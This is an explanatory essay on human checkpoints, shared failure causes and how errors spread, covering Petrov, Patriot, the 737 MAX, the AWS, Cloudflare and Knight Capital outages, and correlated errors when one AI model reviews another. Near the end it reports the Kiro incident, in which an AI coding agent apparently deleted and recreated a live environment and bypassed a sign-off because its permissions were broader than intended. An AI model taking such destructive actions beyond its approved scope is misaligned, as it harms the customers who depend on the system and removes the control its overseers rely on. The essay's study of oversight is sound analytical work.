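On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The cause was probably sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

The system's designers had tried to prevent this. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that the satellites watched the American missile fields at an angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. The angle also made false alarms less likely, because light from clouds or snow had to pass through a lot of atmosphere to reach the sensor. That night, the alignment of sun, cloud and satellite seems to have caused a false alarm anyway.

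Petrov had less independent information than the Americans. Soviet ground radars could not detect a missile until it rose above their horizon, so the lack of a radar detection in the first minutes was consistent with a real attack. In interviews years later, he said he had reasoned from the report itself that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles when the other side had more than enough left to retaliate. He also knew that engineers had rushed the system into service and did not fully trust it. He called his decision a guess and put the odds at about even.

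Petrov's first argument fits the ratio above, because a real first strike would very rarely consist of five missiles, while a malfunction could produce any number. He relied on the satellite for his data, but he judged them using knowledge of strategy that was independent of it. This kind of independence helps only when the error is implausible. A fault that had shown hundreds of missiles, as NORAD's did in 1979, would have left Petrov with little reason to doubt the warning except his distrust of the system.

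Much of this account rests on Petrov's own word, given long after the event, when journalists were already calling him the man who saved the world. The alarm is well established, but other evidence can't confirm his state of mind.

Petrov, the officer who doubted the warning, could not order a launch. His job was to pass a judgment up to the warning system's commanders, and the General Staff and the political leadership would have had to act on it. Any of them might have waited for radar confirmation. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) therefore goes too far in crediting him alone with stopping a Soviet retaliatory launch.

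They might also have been more willing than he was to believe the warning. A secret American review, quoted in The World, concluded that Soviet leaders thought the United States was seeking the ability to strike first. If so, the four conditions can vary along a chain of command, because the officer at the screen knew most about the system's faults and the people with authority to act had the strongest reasons to expect an attack.

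### Spring 2003: two aircraft and the Patriot

The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them by how they fly and fires missiles at those classified as hostile. In automatic mode it fires unless the crew stops it, and in semi-automatic mode the crew has to approve before it fires. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft: a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

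The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because the criteria for that class were too broad. The crew therefore believed that a missile was heading towards them, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

The crew also had a second source of information. Military aircraft carry equipment that identifies them as friendly by answering a coded radio signal. The crew sent the signal and got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's equipment had probably failed without its crew knowing, and the battery did not have the codes for another identification mode. The lack of a reply was poor evidence of a threat, because an enemy missile and a friendly aircraft with broken equipment both fail to answer. A reply would have identified the aircraft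 as friendly, but without one the crew had only the computer's classification to rely on.

The battery was also short of communications equipment, still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor view of the wider air picture. A controller following the Tornado's flight home could have given them separate information in a few words. Training weakened the check further because, according to the inquiry, it had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms. The inquiry also thought that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

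In the second shootdown, the Patriot identified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre, a battalion officer ordered the battery to ready its launchers. The people involved thought they would still decide whether to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready.

In January 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It found that the identification equipment had performed poorly and that batteries were badly connected to other sensors and commanders. It also criticised the system's largely automatic operation, in which crews learned to trust the software. Automatic operation suits a heavy missile attack, when people can't keep up, but over Iraq there were many friendly aircraft and few Iraqi missiles. The Board recommended giving the operators more control.

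Giving the operators more control would not have been enough without giving them more information. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire, but their computer indicated that they had a minute to live, and they had no other information to contradict it. In the human reliability handbook's terms, they were close to complete dependence on the computer.

### What the comparison supports

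| Decision | Separate information | Time | Authority to refuse | Reason to doubt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the November 1979 warning as real | Satellites and radars | 6 to 8 minutes | Yes | Sensors silent | Rejected |
| Treat the 3 June 1980 warning as real | Satellites, radars, telephone | Minutes | Yes | Sensors silent, screens disagreed | Rejected |
| Start bomber engines, 3 June 1980 | The same | Under 2 minutes | No | The same | Acted on |
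| Report the September 1983 warning as real | Little at first | Minutes | Yes | Only five missiles, new system | Rejected |
| Fire at the Tornado, March 2003 | A failed identification signal | About 1 minute | Yes, but trained to trust the system | Little | Acted on |

The two rows for 3 June 1980 come closest to a controlled comparison. The fault and the sensors were the same, but the officers were free to act on their doubts in only one of the two decisions. The comparison is still imperfect because starting engines, unlike going to war, was reversible. The warning centres and the Patriot battery differed in nearly every way, so comparing them can't show which condition mattered most. Petrov's case suggests that a strong enough reason to doubt can make up for missing data, but it is only one case, and by his own estimate it could have gone either way.

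Time and information are also hard to separate. An extra minute helps if data from another radar will arrive or the target will turn in that time, but it adds very little if the person will still be looking at the same output from the same computer.

These cases are also a poor sample. People remember Petrov because he was right and the Tornado because its crew died. There would be little record of an officer who wrongly dismissed an alarm that turned out not to matter, or of a machine that rejected a false signal before anyone saw it. Before June 1980, NORAD did not keep records of false data from its own computers, though its spokesmen thought the computers produced it two or three times a year. Counting famous rescues therefore overstates, by an unknown amount, how often people correct the system's errors.

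Even the American successes are disputed. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the whole system had worked in June 1980, because people caught the electronics' errors. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, finds this too reassuring. If the false data had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, he argues, officers might have been jumpier and launched the bombers or worse. The human check is weakest in these conditions, because a crisis gives everyone a reason to believe the alarm, and a Soviet test would have made the satellites show real launches just when the officers needed them to show none.

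### Commitments on human control of nuclear weapons

Several governments have promised to keep people involved in nuclear decisions. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France each committed to maintaining human involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision itself. Neither commitment is a treaty, and Biden left office two months after the meeting.

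The 2022 undertaking covers the information that reaches a leader as well as the order to fire, so in cases like NORAD's it would include the officers who check a warning against the sensors. The statement with China mentions only the decision. A government could comply with it while automating every step of warning, and its leader would then have to decide within a few minutes, relying on one processed display.

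Neither commitment specifies what the person must be able to see, how long they must have or whether they may refuse. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, built in the 1980s, shows how limited a human check can be. If contact with the leadership had ceased and nuclear weapons were exploding, a few officers in a deep bunker, with almost nobody to ask, could have sent up rockets that would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

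## Single sensors and shared faults

The third premise is that once nobody is checking, errors pass through one component whose failure alone causes the harm. That depends on the machinery that remains. Some systems rely on a single part, while others have several parts that look like backups for one another but fail together from the same cause, which is just as dangerous and much harder to see on a diagram.

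### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with a flight-control function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When the aircraft seemed close to a stall, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a sensor that measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one per flight, alternating between them.

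Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on both flights. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but the Indonesian accident investigators also listed the reliance on a single sensor among nine contributing factors in their final report, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019).

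MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly because of a separate mistake in the software. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* explains that MCAS should have reset only after the measured angle had fallen back below the threshold, but it reset whenever the pilots adjusted the stabiliser. Each correction therefore allowed MCAS to push the nose down again.

Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, an Air Force refuelling tanker. That version used at least two sensors, had limited power and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the stick. On the 737 MAX, by contrast, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in March 2016 and raised the maximum stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

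### Pilots as the backup

Boeing accepted a single sensor partly because it assumed pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS activation as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they train for, and deal with it within four seconds. (AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* gives three seconds, perhaps because the longer figure includes time to recognise the problem.) Boeing therefore did not rate a false activation as dangerous enough to require a second sensor.

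Boeing had evidence against this assumption by 2012. In a simulator test, one of its pilots, working with a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic", a word that in aviation safety normally means the loss of the aircraft. An engineer asked colleagues whether they should classify the failure as catastrophic, assuming that some pilots would not recognise it in time. Boeing repeated the test result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House Committee found no sign that anyone had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The chief project engineer who approved MCAS told the committee's staff that he had not known about the test, the single sensor or the repeated activations.

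The four-second assumption also did not account for the other effects of a bad sensor. On the Lion Air flight, the false reading produced wrong airspeed and altitude displays and set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found that Boeing had not tested the combined effect of these alerts or how they might affect the pilots' choice of procedure. An international panel of aviation authorities looked for studies supporting the FAA's guidance on reaction times and found none.

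Pilots also knew little about the system. On the morning Boeing's managers approved the more powerful MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight manual. The FAA official, unaware of the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew of the redesign.

The Lion Air aircraft had survived the same fault the day before. A third pilot, travelling in the spare cockpit seat, worked out what was happening and told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. The captain reported several warnings after landing but didn't mention the switches, so the next crew never learned what had worked.

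The sensor was a single point of failure for the nose-down command but not for the crash, because the crew was a second barrier. The crew prevented a crash on one of the three flights with this fault, with the help of a pilot who happened to be aboard. Three flights are too few to estimate a rate, but they don't support relying on a crew to respond within four seconds.

The 737 MAX still had a human checkpoint, since its pilots could intervene throughout. Boeing left out the second sensor partly because it was confident in them. A human check that exists mainly in theory can create a single point of failure, because designers who trust it may see no need for another safeguard.

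### What the redesign changed

The redesigned MCAS compares the two sensors, and Leeham News reports that the aircraft switches MCAS off if they disagree. According to World of Aviation, MCAS now activates only once when both sensors signal a possible stall, and pilots receive training on it. They also get a warning when the sensors disagree, which airlines previously had to buy as part of an option. A document on the Senate Commerce Committee's website lists six design issues that the FAA required Boeing to correct, and quotes the FAA's November 2020 conclusion that the changes "effectively mitigate" the aircraft's part in the accidents.

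The two sensors are now in series for activating MCAS, because both must work, and in parallel for preventing a false activation, because either can block it. A broken sensor now stops MCAS from activating instead of triggering it by mistake. This is a good trade because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. When two sensors disagree, their readings don't show which is right, so this design suits only functions that are safe to switch off.

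The second sensor's failures also have to be independent of the first's. The House Committee cites a count of at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which ground equipment, birds or other objects damaged these sensors on US aircraft. A flock of birds could hit the sensors on both sides of an aircraft, whereas a badly parked jetway hits only one side.

### How much a shared cause costs

Engineers often estimate the effect of shared causes with the beta-factor model. A fraction β (beta) of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both channels, and the rest are independent. If each channel fails with probability p, then:

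P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose each channel fails one time in a thousand. With no shared causes, both fail with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. If 5% of failures are shared, the probability is 0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)², or about 0.000051, which is about 51 times as high.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both channels fail | Compared with independence |
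|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 time |
| 1% | about 1 in 91,000 | 11 times |
| 5% | about 1 in 20,000 | 51 times |
| 10% | about 1 in 9,900 | 101 times |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times |

When β is 5%, nearly all the risk of total failure comes from the shared causes. Adding a third channel exposed to the same causes therefore reduces that risk by less than 2%, while halving β reduces it by almost half. Making each channel ten times as reliable makes the pair only about ten times as reliable, whereas it would make two independent channels a hundred times as reliable.

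The 5% in this example corresponds to low dependence in Guttmann and Swain's handbook. At high dependence, where β would be 50%, the second channel only about halves the failure rate.

β is hard to estimate because shared failures are rare in well-built systems, so engineers have few events to count and must often rely on judgment. β also depends on the kind of fault. Two computers in different buildings rarely lose power together, but if they run the same program, a flaw in it will affect both.

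That happened in UK air traffic control on 28 August 2023. The software that processes flight plans could not handle one whose route included two different waypoints with the same name. The primary system shut down to avoid passing unsafe data to controllers. The backup then ran the same software on the same flight plan and shut down as well, so β was 1 for this fault.

Both systems stopped when the data looked wrong, as the redesigned MCAS does. On the 737 MAX, stopping does very little harm. In air traffic control, staff had to process flight plans by hand and could not keep up, so airlines cancelled large numbers of flights.

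### Three updaters and one address record

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a major outage in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, lasted more than fourteen hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the address records of DynamoDB, a database service. Computers find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into machines' numerical addresses.

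A program called the DNS Planner decides which machines should receive traffic and writes this into a plan. Programs called DNS Enactors then apply the plan to the address records. AWS ran three Enactors independently in three zones, so that updates would continue if one of them failed. The outage began as follows:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, which it was. It then began applying the plan but met unusually long delays.
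2. The Planner kept producing newer plans. A second Enactor picked up one of these and quickly applied it to every record.
3. The second Enactor started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At the same time, the delayed Enactor reached the main record for the region and overwrote the newer plan with its old one. Its check from step 1 was out of date by then, so nothing stopped it.
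5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the active one. This emptied the address record, and computers that looked up DynamoDB could not connect to it.
6. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state, in which none of the three Enactors could apply a new plan.

The record went empty at 11:48 p.m. Engineers identified the cause 50 minutes later. They had to restore the records by hand and finished by 2:25 a.m.

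None of the Enactors had broken down. The fault came from two of them interacting while working at different speeds, so a single Enactor would presumably have avoided it. The three Enactors are in parallel for applying an update, because any one of them can do it, but closer to being in series for keeping the record correct, because one wrong update is enough to spoil it. AWS's protection against missed actions added a way for a wrong action to happen, and the record that all three Enactors could change was the single point of failure.

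The AWS case shows how automation can fail without a human checkpoint, but it does not show that a person would have prevented the failure. AWS had not recently removed a checkpoint. Human approval of every change was never practical because DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which the software updates frequently as machines break or AWS adds capacity. An approver would also have seen a request to delete a very old plan, which is normally the right thing to do.

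An automatic check would suit this fault better. The Enactor could compare the plans again when it writes, or the system could block empty records from being published. After the outage, AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide. It said that before turning them back on, it would fix the timing fault and add protections against incorrect plans.

Restoring the records did not end the outage. The software that manages AWS's physical servers depends on DynamoDB and had gradually lost contact with those servers. When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to reconnect to so many servers at once that its attempts timed out and went back into the queue, adding to the overload. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers had to limit incoming work and restart selected machines.

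Later, an automatic safeguard took working machines out of service. The machines had not yet received their network settings, so they failed their health checks. Engineers restored the lost capacity by switching off automatic failover.

The outage also showed that distance alone does not make systems independent. Customers who kept copies of their database tables in other regions could still use them. But some customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service, could not run queries in any region for about an hour and a half, because Redshift looked up user groups through a service in Northern Virginia.

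AWS's support site moved to another region as planned, but invalid responses from its account-information system locked out legitimate users. The site was set up to bypass that system only if the system failed to respond. Backups often take over only when a component stops responding, so they don't help when it returns wrong answers.

### Twenty-seven programmers and the same mistakes

If identical programs share their flaws, the obvious remedy is to have different people write separate versions. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus describe the experiment and repeat it with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026).

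Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and did not communicate with one another. Every program passed 200 random tests before the main experiment, which ran all 27 on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later analysis traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in particular geometric calculations.

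The students had not copied from one another, but some inputs were hard for everybody. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the same reasoning to a program that produces work and another that checks it, using a model that Eckhardt and Lee developed for software. Let b be the chance that the builder makes an error on a given input, and t the chance that the checker misses it. Both vary from one input to the next. The chance that an error gets past both is:

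P(error escapes) = average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive when inputs that are hard for the builder also tend to be hard for the checker. In an invented example, one input in a hundred is difficult. The builder and the checker each fail on 10% of the difficult inputs and never on the easy ones, so each fails at an average rate of 0.001. Multiplying the averages gives one escaped error in a million. The true rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, a hundred times higher, even though neither program influences the other.

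The covariance can also be negative. If the builder is weak at geometry and the checker is weak at reading dates, the two together do better than independent checks would. Diversity therefore helps most when designers deliberately pair components with different weaknesses, instead of hoping that different authors will produce them.

Ron and colleagues gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, combining 23 language models with five agent systems and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. On a million further cases, 27 of those 48 programs made no errors, but the others often failed on the same cases. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, two or more would have been expected to fail on about 115 cases, but this happened on 429. Among the 13 programs written in Pascal, the expected number was fewer than three and the actual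 number was 419.

One geometric mistake caused most of the problems. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle containing them, especially when the points lie almost in a line. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems. In 81 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

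Letting three programs vote still reduced the average from 387 failures per million cases to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of the failures. Without that program, the average for a single program was about 173 per million.

The experiment covers one specification, with one attempt per combination. The specification is decades old and a well-known teaching exercise, so the models' training data may contain solutions to it, including wrong ones. This would make the models' failures more alike than they would be on a new problem.

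### Whether a second AI model can replace the human reviewer

Organisations that find human review slow can use another AI model as the reviewer. The second model is fast and does not get fatigued, but it may make the same mistakes as the first.

Suppose the second model answers each question itself and raises an alarm whenever the answers differ. An error by the first model passes only if the second is also wrong and gives the same wrong answer:

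P(error passes) = P(second is wrong when first is wrong) × P(same answer when both are wrong)

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and the other, Stanford's Helm, covering 71. On Helm, the two models chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On the other leaderboard, where most questions had more options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

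More recent models still seem to have this problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Weaker models lowered the vote's accuracy, but shared errors must have played a large part. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time.

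These figures count only the cases in which both models were wrong, so they do not measure how often an AI reviewer misses errors. As a hypothetical example, if the second model is wrong on 40% of the questions that the first gets wrong, 60% agreement lets 24% of the first model's errors pass, and 87% agreement lets 35% pass. An organisation would have to measure the actual percentage for its own two models. By comparison, an operator in a chemical plant must miss no more than 10% to count as a safeguard.

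Buying the second model from another company may help less than expected. After allowing for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that on Helm, two models from the same company agreed on their wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies. Accuracy had a stronger effect, and the most accurate models made the most similar errors. Goel and colleagues, cited by Ghanem, also found that errors become more alike as models improve, and argued that this weakens the case for using models to oversee one another. An organisation that picks the two best models may therefore get fewer mistakes from each but find that the models have a larger proportion of them in common.

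Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models. The graders consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too. The inflation was often larger for models from the grader's own company. Grading is closer to review than the agreement figures are, but this test still used exam questions. A model reviewing an AI agent's actions has to judge whether a payment or a piece of code is right, and its errors may be either more or less correlated with the agent's than they would be on an exam.

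Ghanem proposes a measure that would work for such tasks: the reviewer's miss rate on the machine's own errors divided by its miss rate on errors that somebody else planted. A ratio of 1 suggests independence, and a higher ratio means that the reviewer is weakest where the machine is weak. Planted errors alone can't reveal this. In DARPA's 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, which Ghanem describes, automated systems working without people found 54 of 63 vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in software. They missed only 14%, but this result doesn't measure how many flaws they would find in code that they had written themselves.

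A high ratio doesn't rule out an AI reviewer, because a human reviewer's errors are also correlated with the machine's. In an invented example, an AI reviewer misses 5% of planted errors and 20% of the machine's own, a ratio of four. A person misses 20% when working alone and 60% when depending heavily on the machine, a ratio of three. The AI reviewer misses fewer of the machine's errors, even though its errors are more strongly correlated by Ghanem's measure. Nobody seems to have measured both kinds of reviewer on the same machine's errors in a real organisation.

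An AI reviewer, like a human one, needs the original evidence. A reviewer that can read the invoice itself may be more independent than a better model that sees only the first model's summary.

If many companies replace their reviewers with the same AI model, each company might be safer than before, but they will now share a single point of failure, like the twenty sites with identical software in the first section.

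Kim and colleagues looked for a similar effect in hiring by simulating 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random and independently. Some of these rejections were not errors, since every firm was filling the same job and an unsuitable applicant should do badly everywhere. But an applicant whom all the models wrongly ranked low would also have got no interview, even though the firms were using different models.

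## Delay as protection: how far an error spreads before anyone can stop it

A fault that gets past every check goes on doing damage until somebody stops it. A slow human step limits the damage even when the person notices nothing, because the machine takes fewer wrong actions before someone else finds the fault. When a machine repeats the same kind of action, the harm is roughly:

Harm = wrong actions per hour × harm per action × hours until someone detects and stops them

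In a hypothetical example, a faulty program refunds every customer $50 too much. It issues 600 refunds an hour on its own, but only 60 when a clerk has to approve each one, even though the clerk doesn't read them.

| How the company finds the fault | Program alone | With the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts check at the end of an eight-hour day | 4,800 wrong refunds, $240,000 | 480 wrong refunds, $24,000 |
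| Alert after 100 wrong refunds, then an hour to stop the program | 700 wrong refunds, $35,000 | 160 wrong refunds, $8,000 |

When the accounts check reveals the fault, the clerk cuts the loss by nine-tenths. The clerk helps less when the alert reveals it, because the first 100 wrong refunds go out at either speed. Slowness therefore protects most when a fault is discovered at a fixed time or through outside information, and least when errors have to accumulate before anyone notices.

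A human checkpoint usually limits how many actions happen in an hour and delays each one. The limit reduces harm even if nobody is looking for errors, but the delay helps only if something can reveal the error in the meantime. If a bad file sits unread in a queue for an hour and then goes to every machine at once, the damage starts an hour later but is just as large.

Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), a work of sociology, describes systems as tightly coupled when their steps follow one another with no slack, so trouble in one step reaches the next before anyone can intervene. In a loosely coupled system, people can hold back a batch or improvise a substitute, but in a tightly coupled one, designers have to build in buffers beforehand. Removing a human step usually tightens the coupling. A clerk's in-tray, for example, acts as a buffer, but probably nobody designed it as one, so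 designers may not think to replace it when they automate the clerk's work.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. It lost over $460 million because of a fault in SMARS, a program that sent its orders to the exchanges. These details come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

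SMARS received "parent" orders and filled each one by sending out one or more "child" orders. An old function called Power Peg was still on its servers, though Knight had stopped using it in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop it once a parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and did not retest Power Peg.

In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had once switched Power Peg on. The failure then unfolded as follows:

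1. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on SMARS's eight servers. A technician missed one server, and no second technician checked the work.
2. On 1 August, from 8:01 a.m., early orders set off automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff had received 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
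3. After the market opened, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and switched Power Peg on. Without its counter, it kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already full.
4. While the system was still trading, staff tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven correct servers. The flag then switched on Power Peg there too.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades, or about 1,480 a second, with an average loss of $115 each. If a person had needed ten seconds to approve each child order, only 270 would have gone out in that time, and at the same average loss they would have cost Knight about $31,000. But no broker could do business this way. SMARS alone accounted for about 1% or more of trading in listed US shares.

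Checking the installation before the code went live would have cost far less, and Knight had time to do it. The installation began five days before the new programme, and the first email arrived 89 minutes before the market opened, but nobody used the time to check. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have found the missed server and averted the losses.

Knight also had people on the loop. At the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool did not display the limit, gave no automatic alerts, fell behind when trading was heavy and could not stop new orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by nearly $2.5 million a second on average, to a total of about $6.65 billion. An automatic stop at the account's limit would have acted within about a second, faster than any person reading a screen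 could. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

Knight had a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Test data had also got into live operation at NORAD in 1979. Knight fixed the system involved in the 2011 loss but did not ask whether its other programs could send wrong orders.

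The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The order is better evidence for the SEC's general point that the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event" than for the danger of removing human checkpoints, because it does not describe a checkpoint that Knight had removed.

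### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

An outage at Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, shows that detecting a fault quickly is not enough if stopping it takes hours. Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a file that helps its machines distinguish human visitors from bots. A program rebuilt the file every five minutes and sent it to the entire network.

At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database that supplied the file. The query that generated the file then returned duplicate rows, which pushed the number of features (the traits used to recognise bots) above 200, the most that the traffic-routing software could handle. The software normally used about 60. The newer version crashed, and visitors got error pages. The older version kept running but gave all traffic a score of zero, so customers who had set rules to block bots also blocked real people.

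Cloudflare gives the start of the outage as 11:20 in its text and 11:28 in its timeline. ThousandEyes (2025), a network-monitoring service, saw failures from about 11:30 and, within minutes, errors across a significant share of the services that depend on Cloudflare. One of Cloudflare's automated tests detected the problem at 11:31, and engineers began investigating a minute later. They did not stop the program from sending out new files until 14:24.

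Part of the delay arose because Cloudflare was updating the database gradually. Only some of the database's machines had the new permissions, so each five-minute run could produce either a good file or a bad one. The effects reached every machine on the network at once, so the whole network would recover and then fail again, which looked to the engineers like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, hosted elsewhere, also happened to go down, which added to their suspicion.

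The fault was detected after about three minutes but took nearly three hours to stop, so better alarms would have helped very little. Limiting how many machines received each new file at first could have helped much more, provided that engineers watched those machines before sending the file to the rest.

A human approver would have been a poor way to provide that limit. The program produced 288 files a day, nearly all of them fine, so the approver would soon have been accepting them out of habit. A person comparing file sizes might have noticed the duplicates, but a program can compare sizes too. Cloudflare's plans include checking the configuration files it generates as strictly as those its users supply, and adding more switches that turn off a feature everywhere.

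### The Kiro incident and Amazon's peer review

The harm relation fits a stream of similar actions. If a machine does its damage in a single step, slowing its later actions doesn't help, so the pause has to come before that step. A December 2025 incident at AWS, separate from the October outage, seems to have been of this kind, though Amazon and some of its employees give different explanations for it.

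According to the employees' account, first reported by the *Financial Times* and summarised by GeekWire, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without human intervention, and called such outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

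Amazon blames user error, saying that a misconfigured role (the set of permissions a person or program works under) caused the interruption and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same result. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon says no customer asked about it. The *Financial Times* reported a second AWS incident involving AI tools. Amazon denies this, and an AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere in Amazon.

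The two explanations of the December incident are compatible, because Amazon explains why the deletion was possible and the employees attribute the decision to Kiro. In its statement, Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. A news digest, Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, adds that two people normally have to sign off Kiro's changes, but that Kiro had its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected. If that is right, Amazon still had a human checkpoint, but a permissions error let Kiro bypass it.

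Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment. It is less clear that an engineer would have, because people tend to stop and ask a colleague before deleting a live system.

Amazon responded with several safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the live systems that customers use. Reviewing access should take less time than reviewing every action an agent proposes. Access review addresses the error Amazon describes, but an agent with the correct permissions could still make a bad decision.

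### The reported sign-off rule of March 2026

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026, including one that stopped customers from checking out for about six hours. The *Financial Times* then reported, in a story reposted on SoylentNews, that senior vice-president Dave Treadwell had announced that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. A briefing note for a staff meeting on 10 March listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" and a "high blast radius" (faults that spread widely) among the features of recent incidents.

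Amazon denies that it made such a rule. It said reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false, in a statement that *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) dates to 11 March. It also told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

Other internal documents suggest that Amazon did tighten its approvals in some way. The Indian Express article *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages* cites a Business Insider report in which Treadwell promised temporary "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the retail business. Engineers would have to document changes more thoroughly and get more approvals. NDTV describes a 90-day reset covering about 335 critical systems.

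Amazon may have added approvals for every change to those systems, whether or not the engineer had used AI. That would fit both the documents and the denial, but it would not explain the sentence about senior engineers that the *Financial Times* attributed to Treadwell.

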